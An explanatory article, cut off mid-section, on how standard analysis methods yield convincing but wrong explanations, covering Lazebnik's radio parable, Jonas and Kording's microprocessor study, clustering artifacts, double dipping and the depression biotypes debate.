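# Plausible but wrong explanations from analysis tools, and how systems with known structure expose them

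## What makes an explanation plausible but wrong?

A plausible but wrong explanation convinces knowledgeable readers but misdescribes how a system works. Such explanations occur wherever researchers infer hidden workings from measurements, as in cell biology, neuroscience and the study of neural networks, and standard methods can produce them even when applied correctly. An explanation is faithful if it matches the system's mechanism, meaning its parts and the steps by which they produce its behaviour. Readers who do not already know the mechanism can usually judge only whether an explanation convinces them, not whether it is faithful.

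### The radio and the computer

The best-known illustration is a thought experiment about a transistor radio, from Lazebnik's *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). In the early 2000s biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and many of the papers contradicted one another. Lazebnik suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems in general. To find it, he followed his high school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, and chose a broken radio. Engineers know how radios work, and this one had about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell.

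Lazebnik's imaginary biologists are studying a radio and know only that it should play music. They obtain many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts into families by shape, colour and size. They change the parts' colours to see if the sound gets worse, and publish extensively on slight distortions that a trained ear can detect. Then they remove parts one at a time. One of them finds that removing a certain wire stops the music completely. The wire connects the radio to a long extendable object, which they name the Most Important Component, or Mic. They then find that the Mic has to be metal and works better when it is longer, which seems to explain why it extends.

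A graduate student elsewhere then finds a graphite object, called the Really Important Component, or Ric. The radio also needs this object, though its length hardly matters, and the student shows that the radio can play without the Mic. Some radios need the Mic while others, apparently identical, need the Ric. The two camps argue until a third researcher finds the Undoubtedly Most Important Component, a switch that determines which of the two components matters. Lazebnik doesn't explain the joke, but the Mic and Ric are easy to recognise as aerials for different wavebands, with the switch selecting between them.

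The biologists end up with a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. Sometimes this is enough to fix the radio. If a part that is red in working radios is black and smells of burnt paint in the broken one, a new red part will probably fix it. But the radio also has tunable parts, and several of them may be out of adjustment. A badly adjusted part looks the same as a well adjusted one and has the same connections, so the catalogue does not show the fault. Removal experiments show that the radio needs a part, but not what value the part must have. The biologists would have to find the right settings by trial and error, and five tunable parts with ten positions each allow 100,000 combinations.

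*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) imagines neuroscientists who find a computer and study it as they would a brain. One measures voltages and finds that the disk controller is more active during disk access. Others photograph the heat that each part gives off and map "networks" of parts that warm up together. They also compare 25 normal machines with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and can then diagnose other machines. A neurophysiologist finds a spot in the processor that responds to certain numbers and concludes that it lies in a number representation area. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and shows that those with faulty video all have damage to the video card. All these findings are correct, and some are useful, but nobody could build a computer from them.

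Both stories are invented, including their outcomes, so they show that methods could fail in this way but not that real methods do. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later actually ran the experiment, using a microprocessor.

### Regularity, mechanism and story

The Mic helps separate three things that a result can be: a true regularity in the data, a true statement about the mechanism, and a satisfying story. A regularity is a pattern that recurs when somebody repeats the measurement. A satisfying story ties the observations together and leaves the reader feeling that they make sense.

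The finding that a longer Mic gives better sound is a real regularity, and anyone who extends the rod on enough radios, with the switch in the right position, will see it again. The explanation is also plausible. The Mic sits at the end of the one essential wire, its length matters, and the telescoping design now has a purpose, so the name seems justified. But the claim about mechanism, that the music depends on the Mic, is false, because the radio plays without it once somebody turns the switch. Nobody made a measurement error, and repeating the study on a thousand more radios with the same switch setting would make the regularity more certain without correcting the claim about mechanism.

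Lazebnik treated repair as the test of understanding, but a repair can succeed even when the explanation of the fault is wrong. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues wrote a program, described in *LUCA* (2026), that generates artificial organisms. These are networks of interacting genes with invented names, in which one gene or signal can be stuck in an abnormal state. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), the same group gave such organisms, with 20 genes each, to seven language models. Each model could run up to 31 experiments, then had to name the fault before attempting a cure. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both cured all 20, but Opus correctly diagnosed 55 per cent and Sonnet 35 per cent.

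The cures worked because a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault that lies elsewhere. In one session the model tested its suspect gene in three ways, and each result counted against that gene. Fourteen experiments later the model named the gene anyway, and its cure succeeded. This was not a rare lapse. Across all seven models, in 91 per cent of the sessions where a rival fault fitted the initial symptoms and some experiment could rule it out, the model had run at least one experiment that separated the true fault from a rival, and in those sessions it named the right fault only 30 per cent of the time. The group does not claim that the same rates hold in real biology. (The original simulation had some errors that may shift the numbers in the *LUCA* paper; the cure rates given here come from a corrected scoring.)

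### Systems with known structure

Gogleva and colleagues could count wrong diagnoses only because they had written the faults themselves. On an unfamiliar system, researchers can check a regularity by repeating the measurement, and they can tell whether an explanation satisfies them, but they don't yet know the mechanism. To find out whether a method identifies mechanisms, they need a system with known structure, which is one whose workings people know independently of the analysis being tested.

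There are several ways to get a system with known structure. People may have built it to a design, as with a radio or a computer, so the plans supply the correct explanation. Or they may have simulated it, as with the artificial organisms, in which case the program's author can also look up what any experiment would have shown, even if nobody ran it.

Researchers may also plant a known structure in a system that is otherwise hard to interpret. *Pando* (2026), a test of tools for looking inside AI models, uses models that follow a known decision tree, which is a fixed sequence of questions leading to an answer. It scores each tool by how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour on new cases. This kind of planting determines what the model does but may leave open how the model does it internally.

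Finally, researchers can remove a certain kind of structure from a system, for instance by shuffling the data or replacing everything a program has learned with random numbers. If a tool still reports that structure, its result is wrong.

People can build something without knowing how it works. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, retells an experiment by the engineers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who let physical circuits evolve by trial, error and selection towards producing a steady oscillation. They allowed no capacitors, the usual component for setting the timing. Half the runs came within 1 per cent of the target frequency, yet the circuits resembled no known oscillator, and computer simulations of them did not oscillate. The circuits also stopped working when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope or even a nearby soldering iron. Evolution had produced a radio, which was picking up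 a signal from a nearby computer through a long printed track that served as an aerial. Schultz notes that the engineers resorted to unplugging things, much like Lazebnik's biologists, though they found the parts of a radio quickly once they knew to look for one. Removing parts is a reasonable way to get clues, but researchers go wrong when they treat a list of the removals that stopped a system working as an explanation of how it works.

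### Controls and null models

In ordinary research, known systems serve mostly as controls. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, use the example of a trial that tests whether caffeinated coffee raises blood pressure more than decaffeinated coffee does. Some volunteers could drink nothing and sit quietly, which should leave their blood pressure unchanged. If their readings rise anyway, something other than coffee is responsible, perhaps the cuff or the wait. This is a negative control, which more generally means running the whole analysis on something known to lack the effect, where the right answer is "nothing found". Neuroscientists once did this by scanning a dead salmon, which had no brain activity to detect.

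Other volunteers could take a drug that is known to raise blood pressure. If their readings stay flat, the trial cannot detect a rise, and a flat reading after coffee means little. This is a positive control, which runs the whole analysis on something known to contain the effect to check that the analysis finds it. The decaffeinated coffee is the comparison that isolates caffeine, not a control of either kind. It may raise blood pressure a little by itself, since drinking any fluid does so in some people.

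Hunter and colleagues point out that scientists use the word "control" loosely, for everything from no treatment to the usual treatment to a different population. This matters because a negative control must meet two conditions, which *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out for studies of disease. It must lack the causal connection being tested, and it must be open to the same sources of error as the real comparison. Volunteers who sit quietly in another building, with a different nurse and a better blood pressure cuff, meet only the first condition, so their flat readings would wrongly suggest that the real comparison is free of those errors.

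A null model is a precise description of data or a system without the claimed structure. Researchers use it as a comparison to see what results arise anyway. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, gets the same side six times in a row, and concludes that the coin has streaks. The null model here is a fair coin whose tosses do not influence each other. That coin produces a run of six or more in about four out of five sequences of 100 tosses, so the run, though real, is no evidence that the coin is streaky.

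### Neural networks

Many of the systems in later sections are neural networks, programs made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own number, called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With this function, a unit with weights 2 and −1 outputs 2 (6 minus 4) when it receives 3 and 4, and 0 when it receives 1 and 4, because the sum is −2. The outputs of the units on a given input make up the network's internal activity, which changes with the input even though the weights of a finished network are fixed.

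The weights come from training. A training program gives the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. Programmers draw most of the starting weights at random, because if all the weights started at zero, the units in a layer would learn the same thing.

A random network has the same layout as the network under study but random, untrained weights. Because it has learned nothing, it is a convenient negative control for any tool that is supposed to show what a network has learned. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training, points to two popular kinds of tool that produce plausible readings of random networks. A random network still turns inputs into internal activity, and patterns in the inputs can survive that process. A tool may therefore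 pick up something real about the data and present it as something about the network.

People design a neural network's layout and training procedure, but nobody writes its weights by hand. In this respect, a trained network is closer to Bird and Layzell's evolved circuit than to Lazebnik's radio. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They add that two networks with identical inputs and outputs can carry out very different computations.

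### Is language to blame?

Lazebnik himself thought explanations go wrong because biology lacks a formal, quantitative language. An engineer's circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the values that matter, such as the capacitance of each capacitor, so any engineer can use it to calculate what the circuit will do. He complained that biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle and connect it to everything else with arrows. This fits the case of the badly tuned radio well, because the values missing from the biologists' diagram are the ones that need adjusting.

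Others have taken up the complaint. *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* describes decades of disarray in how biologists name genes and measure biological activity. Boniolo, D'Agostino and Di Fiore (2010), in *Zsyntax*, proposed a language for writing biological processes as logical deductions. Michael (2025), in *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?*, credits Lazebnik's call with leading to ontologies, the controlled vocabularies that biological databases use. However, the best known ontology, the Gene Ontology, was under way before 2002.

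Brown instead thinks that neuroscience mainly lacks a shared theory of mechanism against which to test results. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, objects that engineering descriptions suit designed things, whereas organisms carry leftovers of their history. For example, aliens with a perfect model of a smartphone's electronics could not learn why its keyboard begins with QWERTY without comparing many phones and, eventually, old typewriters.

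A formal language would probably make wrong explanations easier to catch, since an explanation with specific numbers can fail in more ways than a diagram of arrows. But the lack of one is probably not the whole cause. Researchers who have a neural network's files can read every weight and operation exactly, which is more than any circuit diagram gives an engineer, and they still arrive at convincing explanations that are wrong.

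## What did neuroscience's methods find in a computer chip?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out Brown's thought experiment by applying seven standard methods for studying brains to the processor of an old games console. They wanted to get around a problem Jonas describes in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Neuroscientists need suitable data to tell whether an analysis method works, but they need a method they trust to tell whether their data are useful. A processor avoids this problem because its structure is already known. The results looked much like results from brains, but Jonas and Kording judged that the results came nowhere near explaining the chip.

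### The chip and its correct description

The MOS 6502 appeared in 1975 and ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari console. A team called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casings of several of these chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under microscopes, and used the images to work out, partly by hand, how the transistors connect. The reconstruction contains 3,510 transistors that act as switches. Each has three terminals, and the voltage on one of them, the gate, determines whether current can flow between the other two. The team also inferred 1,018 simpler transistors that hold wires at a high voltage unless something pulls them down, but the analyses cover only the switches.

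Jonas and Kording ran the chip as a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The recordings have no noise or gaps, and the chip does the same thing every time. In place of an animal's behaviours they used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. With nobody playing, they simulated ten seconds of each, enough for more than 250 screen images.

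Most computer science students learn the correct account of such a chip. The processor repeatedly fetches the next instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. Registers hold the values in use, one byte (eight bits) each. An arithmetic unit adds or subtracts these values, and the result goes back to a register or to memory. These parts are made of smaller parts. The arithmetic unit, for example, contains an eight-bit adder, which consists of one-bit adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of a few transistors each. None of these parts is specific to a particular game, because a game is a list of instructions that the processor reads from outside.

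### A wiring map and its "types"

Many neuroscientists hope to map every neuron in a brain and every connection between them, a project called connectomics. The equivalent map of the chip was a clear success, accurate enough for the simulated chip to run real games, and the rest of the study depended on it. It helped that engineers know exactly what a transistor does with its inputs. Neuroscientists do not yet know this for each neuron in a map of a brain.

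To interpret the map, Jonas and Kording used an algorithm they had written earlier to find cell types in neural wiring. It groups components that have similar connections, taking distance into account. They applied it to the region around the X, Y and S registers, and it returned several "types" of transistor in neat spatial patterns. One type contained transistors that hold a stored value in time with the chip's clock. Two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another controlled whether the three registers read a value from a shared set of wires or wrote one to it.

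All 3,510 transistors are of one physical type, so anyone who read the groups as different kinds of component, as a neuroscientist might read groups of neurons, would be wrong about what the chip is made of. The groups do correspond to real differences in what the transistors do, but the algorithm returned them without labels. Jonas and Kording could say what each group did because they already knew about clocks, inverters and registers.

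### The Donkey Kong transistor

For the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording broke one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Breaking any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and breaking any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) In the language of lesion studies, those 186 are Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall transistors.

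An example with invented numbers shows how a transistor can end up in that group. An adder adds the way people do on paper, column by column from the right, carrying a 1 when a column overflows. In binary, 9 + 8 is 1001 + 1000. The fourth column from the right holds two 1s, so the adder writes 0 there and carries 1 into the fifth, giving 10001, which is 17. Suppose one broken transistor holds that carry at 0, so the adder returns 00001, which is 1. Suppose also that each game does one sum while starting up and uses the result to find its next instruction.

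| Game | Sum at start-up | Correct result | Result with the broken transistor | Does the game start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Kong | 9 + 8 | 17 | 1 | No |
| Space Invaders | 3 + 4 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Pitfall | 16 + 32 | 48 | 48 | Yes |

This transistor's function is to pass a carry from the fourth column to the fifth in any program, not to run Donkey Kong, even though breaking it stops that game and neither of the others. If a programmer changed the 9 in Donkey Kong to a 5, the game would run on the broken chip, because 5 + 8 needs no carry. If the programmer also made Space Invaders add 9 and 8, that game would need the transistor instead.

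Jonas and Kording call their own finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding. Which games fail without a given transistor depends as much on what the games compute as on what the transistor does. Similarly, the 1,565 transistors that seemed not to matter were not needed to draw a first frame, but a later part of a game, or a different game, might need them.

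Jonas and Kording lesioned transistors by forcing their inputs high, which left the switches permanently on. A switch that is stuck on can hold a wire at the wrong voltage and so cause failures that a missing switch would not. Strictly speaking, a failed game therefore shows only that the game cannot tolerate a transistor that is stuck on, which doesn't establish that it needs that transistor.

### Recording from the transistors

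Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, a graph of how fast it fires against some property of what the animal sees or does. Some neurons in the visual system, for example, fire most when the animal sees an edge at a certain angle. Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a nerve impulse, and plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel that Space Invaders had most recently displayed. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned, and some of their curves had a single peak, as the curve of a brightness-detecting neuron might.

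None of the five transistors shown directly helps set a pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. For example, if the screen is mostly dark while the program is copying data into memory, a transistor that helps with copying will appear tuned to darkness. Tuning curves from brains have a related weakness, because a neuron that computes something can have a similar curve to the neurons that supply its input or receive its result.

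Jonas and Kording next took 64 transistors with roughly average activity and recorded which ones switched at the same moments during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Although most pairs had little or no correlation, which suggests that the transistors act independently, a model that assumed independence was very poor at predicting how many would switch at once.

A one-bit adder is enough to produce weak correlations between pairs alongside strong coordination overall. Let A and B be two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let C be the last binary digit of their sum, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Any two of the three bits look independent, yet the number of 1s among the three is always 0 or 2. Recordings from neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. But transistors interact in a very simple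 way and produce remarkably similar statistics, so the statistics are weak evidence about the kind of interaction behind them.

Electrodes and brain scanners often measure the combined activity of a whole region. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching of neighbouring transistors in five areas of the chip, each belonging to a known part. The averages looked a lot like brain signals. Their rhythms differed between regions, and the strength of their fluctuations fell roughly in proportion to a fixed power of the frequency, a pattern called a power law. Researchers often take a power law in brain activity as a strong sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself on the border between activity that dies out and activity that spreads without limit.

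The chip's activity really is periodic, since a processor repeats its operations. But the particular frequencies and their locations are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information moves through the chip. A processor can also hardly be said to be in a critical state. The spectrum surprised Jonas and Kording, who had expected much sharper peaks.

### Granger causality

They then used the regional signals to ask which parts of the chip influence which others. Their method was Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969 and which neuroscientists use widely. To test whether a signal X "Granger-causes" a signal Y, an analyst fits two models. The first predicts the present value of Y from its own last *p* values:

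Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + error

The second also uses the last *p* values of X:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₚY(t−p) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₚX(t−p) + error

If the second model makes reliably smaller errors, X Granger-causes Y. Jonas and Kording used a conditional version, which includes the past activity of the other recorded regions in both models. X then Granger-causes Y only if its past adds information that those regions don't already supply. They used the previous 20 steps of activity.

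The method's name overstates what it shows, because one signal can help to predict another without influencing it. Suppose that a hidden part sends out a random 0 or 1 at every step, which reaches X one step later and Y two steps later. Y then always equals the previous value of X. The past of X predicts Y perfectly and the past of Y doesn't help, but removing X would not change Y. The conditional version avoids mistaking this prediction for influence only if the analyst has also recorded the hidden part. The parts of a processor all follow one clock and the same stream of instructions, so an analyst probably has many chances to make this mistake there.

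On the chip, the method found that the decoder influences the registers and the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. It also found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that receives the results of arithmetic. Jonas and Kording confirm that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. But for Donkey Kong the method also reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Without the chip's design, nobody could have told which of these results were correct.

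In an online question session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Kording said that the statisticians who develop such methods know that the "connections" they find are only statistical regularities, but that every experimentalist he had talked to about them wanted to interpret the connections as causal. He called this a serious social problem, since the misunderstanding suits both sides.

### Six components and 25 known signals

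Jonas and Kording applied the last method, non-negative matrix factorisation, to all 3,510 transistors at once. It approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two much smaller ones, X ≈ WH, with no negative numbers in W or H. X had a row for each transistor and a column for each of 100,000 time steps. They chose six components, so H contains six curves over time, and W records how strongly each transistor follows each curve. Together, W and H contain about 621,000 numbers, compared with 351 million in X.

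The researchers compared the six curves with 25 signals in the chip whose purpose they knew. One curve closely followed the clock, the regular pulse that keeps the parts in step. A second followed the opposite phase of the clock, and a third followed the signal that determines whether the processor reads from or writes to memory. All three matches are correct, and the chip, a 6502, uses a two-phase clock.

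However, the authors chose six components because six gave the most interpretable results, and they show particularly interpretable matches from the 150 possible between curves and signals. They say so openly, and brain researchers make similar choices. More importantly, a reader learns very little from the clock and the read-write signal about what the processor does with the information it reads. Researchers often take a match between a component and some variable as a sign that the variable matters to the brain. The matches on the chip are real, but nobody could work out from them the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions. Without the list of 25 signals, a researcher could not have named the six curves.

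### Did the methods really fail?

The authors themselves judged that the methods had failed. They had no score for understanding, and they did not show the results to someone who did not know the chip to see what that person would conclude. This is less of a problem for the specific errors, such as the false Granger arrows, which anyone can check against the design, than for the general claim that the results fall short of "a satisfying understanding", because people disagree about what that is. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a formal definition to settle such cases, and notes that being able to simulate a system can't be enough, as neural networks show.

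The study divided neuroscientists from the start. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience at an early presentation told Jonas they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier. Others said he was taking the analogy much too far and attacking a straw man.

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He told Science News that brains and processors differ in too many ways. Brains are variable, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502. A processor can run any program, while in the brain "the software is the hardware". Methods for understanding one therefore may not work on the other.

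Jonas and Kording reply that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to study. The chip has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also has far fewer parts and does the same thing every time. Brains also have spare circuits, which make lesion studies harder because breaking an important part may have no visible effect.

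However, Sejnowski's point about software weakens the lesion example. An animal's skill depends on how its neurons connect, but a game is software rather than part of the transistors, so a search for Donkey Kong's own transistors could never have succeeded. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying a single neuron can markedly change the behaviour of a worm or a fly, and that tuning curves may suit brains better than chips if brain areas really are more modular.

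How much the objection matters depends on what one concludes from the study. Concluding that these methods will fail on brains requires assuming that brains resemble processors in the relevant ways, and nobody knows whether they do. That assumption isn't needed to conclude that a power law alone does not prove criticality in any system, since a chip with one kind of component and no plausible criticality produced one. Likewise, strong tuning alone does not prove that a component processes the thing it is tuned to.

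Another complaint is that Jonas and Kording used the methods badly. One critic told Jonas that the paper only showed that he was a bad experimentalist. Jonas recalled in *PLOS Science Wednesday* that many neuroscientists agreed with the paper's criticism of every method except the one they used. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive, but they point out that these are the classic tools graduate students learn. They also concede that newer methods might do better, particularly any that look for hierarchies or compare several processors.

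Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University made a stronger version of the complaint to Communications of the ACM. He said that one group's failure to understand a chip does not mean that a whole field will fail to understand the brain after decades of developing special tools and theories. That seems right, and Jonas and Kording nearly agree. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches the field was using.

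### Is starting a game a behaviour?

The most damaging problem with the experiment, which Jonas and Kording raise themselves, is that starting a game involves many computations at once. They write that they could have learned more from the lesions if the processor had been doing the same arithmetic operation at every step. In the adder example, running a program that only added pairs of numbers would soon reveal that the broken transistor spoils exactly those sums that need a carry into the fifth column. They did not write such programs because neuroscientists cannot load one into an animal and find it extremely difficult to design a task that uses only one ability.

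In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues use the result as evidence that measuring and manipulating parts is not enough. But they say that ten seconds of a game with no player is not behaviour, and that even better analysis of a complete recording of a real game would not have helped, because no hypothesis about behaviour was being tested. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the game's figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip produces that behaviour.

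Krakauer and colleagues' best evidence comes from the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress worked out how a brain could do this. Signals from the two ears travel along delay lines of different lengths to cells that respond only when both signals arrive together, so the cell that responds indicates the direction. Later experiments largely confirmed this arrangement in owls. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recordings and anatomy alone would have led anyone to it.

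Jonas said he loved their paper. He and Kording had left out the player because their simulator was too slow for anyone to play for long and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the game's controls.

However, studying the game might not have revealed how the chip works. Krakauer and colleagues themselves report that gerbils and owls locate sounds from the same time differences but use different methods. Similarly, many different processors could run Donkey Kong, and a perfect description of the game would not distinguish between them. Researchers who know the task know what to look for, but they still have to find out which possible mechanism the system uses.

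### Later work on chips

Others have since looked for a test system that is more like a brain. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes neural networks, but acknowledges that nobody knows how these work at an abstract level either, so it is hard to verify that a method has succeeded.

Jonas and Kording thought that better theories would have helped them most. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Engineers who take chips apart start with this kind of knowledge. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering a chip's wiring and working out its higher-level design. One established technique, for example, compares images of the chip with a library of standard components it is likely to contain. Prior knowledge has not made the field reliable, though. The papers came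 with only 30 published sets of tools or data, and the reviewers could reproduce the main results with just seven of them.

Experiments from the outside can also reveal parts of a processor's internal design, at least when the questions are specific. *ProcReverser* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that run experiments on a processor to identify properties of its design, such as those that matter for security. When the evidence for an answer is too weak, the system runs another test to fill the gap. It got 81.3 per cent of the answers right at the first attempt on one commercial processor, and 83 per cent on a simulated one. The task differs from Jonas and Kording's because the agents look for particular properties and do not have to discover what kind of machine they are studying.

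Zorn, Grossman and Ceze responded to the chip study in *Solver Aided Reverse Engineering of Architectural Features*. They argued that the study lacked an intuition about how processors work, and that a researcher can supply one by specifying the form of the explanation and letting a program fill in the details. They tried this on the MSP430, a small processor used in devices such as electronic locks and pacemakers. For arithmetic on single bytes, they limited the search to short sequences of basic operations. They could check each candidate on every possible input, because there are only about a million. The program found short, readable descriptions of most instructions, and these agreed with the manufacturer's manual. The descriptions cover what the instructions do, but not the circuits that carry them out.

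Timing was harder to model. The manual gives a fixed duration for each kind of instruction, but Zorn and colleagues found pairs of instructions that took longer than it predicts, including one that took seven clock cycles instead of six. They therefore allowed the program's model to include a hidden processor state, which can change from one instruction to the next and affect the timing. After a day of computation, the program produced a model with four such states that correctly predicted the timing of every two-instruction sequence in a set of nearly 12 million. The manual's timing table fits on half a page, while the new model consists of two tables with thousands of entries each. Zorn and colleagues admit that the model gives a programmer no insight into the processor. It also gets the timing of some three-instruction sequences wrong.

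## Why do analyses find groups and rhythms in data that have none?

The transistor "types" in the chip study matched real differences in what the transistors did, but even a correctly calculated analysis can find groups and rhythms that don't exist. Clustering algorithms, which sort items by similarity, also return groups when all the items come from one population with no divisions in it. Principal component analysis, a common method for reducing many measurements to a few, turns random data that change slowly into smooth waves.

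### How clustering algorithms make groups

The most popular clustering algorithm is probably k-means, in which the analyst chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The program picks k items at random as starting centres and assigns every item to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of the items assigned to it, reassigns the items, and repeats these two steps until no item changes group.

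Suppose a program is asked to sort seven children, one of each age from 1 to 7, into two groups. It assigns each child to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average age of its group, and repeats until nobody changes group. If the centres start at ages 1 and 2, the first group contains only the one-year-old. The centres then move to 1 and 4.5, which brings the two-year-old into the first group, and then to 1.5 and 5, which brings in the three-year-old. With the centres at 2 and 5.5 nobody changes group, so the program returns the ages 1 to 3 and 4 to 7. If the centres had started at 6 and 7, it would have returned 1 to 4 and 5 to 7. The four-year-old's group depends on the random start, and the procedure cannot return a single group even though there is no gap in the ages.

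Hierarchical clustering starts with every item as its own group, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group remains. The result is a tree in which the height of each branch point shows how far apart two groups were when they merged. The analyst doesn't need to choose a number of groups at the start, and gets separate groups by cutting the tree at some height.

Hierarchical clustering arranges any data in a tree, even data without groups. In *Detection of Significant Groups in Hierarchical Clustering by Resampling*, Sebastiani and Perls (2016) simulated 2,000 items from 13 groups, with 16 measurements per item. They then shuffled each measurement separately among the items, which destroyed the groups, but the algorithm still produced a tree. Branches typically merged at a height of 0.60 in the original data and 0.91 in the shuffled data. Sebastiani and Perls therefore proposed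 cutting a tree at a height that few mergers in shuffled data exceed.

Using shuffled data to set the cut helps, but the method's error rate is easy to misread. In a test on 10,000 simulated data sets that each had a single group, the method divided every one. A "5 per cent" cut lies above 95 per cent of the mergers in shuffled data, so about 5 per cent of the mergers remain above it. For 2,000 items from one population, that means roughly 100 false groups.

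Analysts often choose the number of groups with an index such as the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, or the silhouette index, which compares distances within groups with distances to other groups. They try two groups, three, four and so on, and keep the number with the highest score. Neither index is defined for a single group, so this method always chooses at least two, even when the data have no separate groups.

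### Double dipping

Researchers often check the groups they find by testing whether those groups differ, but this check can fail. Suppose we draw 200 numbers from a single bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. K-means with two groups splits them near the middle. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. The standard deviation within each half is only about 0.6, because each half covers a narrower range than the whole.

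The usual test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error, which is the amount that chance would typically add or subtract:

t = (0.798 + 0.798) / √(0.603²/100 + 0.603²/100) = 1.596 / 0.0853 ≈ 18.7

If the researcher had instead split the numbers by tossing a coin, t would fall outside −2 to 2 only about one time in twenty. A t near 19 gives a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups come from the same population, as they do here.

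The p-value is wrong because its calculation assumes that nobody looked at the numbers when forming the groups. K-means put the high numbers in one group and the low numbers in the other, so the averages had to differ. This mistake is called double dipping. The researcher used the same data to form the hypothesis that there are two groups and to test it. A larger sample makes the problem worse. With 800 numbers, t would be about 37. Repeating the study doesn't help either, because k-means will split another 200 numbers near the same place and produce nearly the same two averages.

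Finding the groups in one half of the data and testing them in the other doesn't solve the problem, as Chen and Witten explain. The researcher still has to assign each new item to a group, using the same values that the test will compare. In the bell-curve example, 100 numbers might give a cut at 0. The researcher would then split the other 100 at 0 and find a t of about 13.

Double dipping also produces errors when the groups are real. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) reports a simulation in which two true groups differed in only the first and last of ten measurements. After k-means, ordinary tests on the other measurements gave p-values that were far too small. The algorithm had used chance differences in all ten measurements to draw its boundary, so the estimated groups differed more than the true ones. A researcher who correctly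 identified two groups would therefore still have been wrong about which measurements distinguished them.

### The biotypes of depression

In 2017 Drysdale and colleagues reported finding four "biotypes" of depression, each with its own pattern of brain connectivity. Doctors diagnose depression from symptoms alone, and patients with the same diagnosis respond differently to treatment, so biological subtypes could have been useful. Patients with one of the biotypes tended to respond well to transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that applies magnetic pulses to the head.

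The researchers scanned 220 patients at rest and measured how closely the activity of different brain regions rose and fell together, which gave about 35,000 connections per patient. They kept the 178 that correlated best with the patients' symptoms. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlated as strongly as possible, followed by a second such pair. The two pairs related broadly to anxiety and to anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. They used hierarchical clustering to group the patients by their two connectivity sums, and the Calinski-Harabasz index was highest for four groups.

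In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) repeated this procedure on 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. At first it seemed to work just as well. The two correlations between connectivity and symptoms were 0.99 and 0.97, and three groups scored best on both indices.

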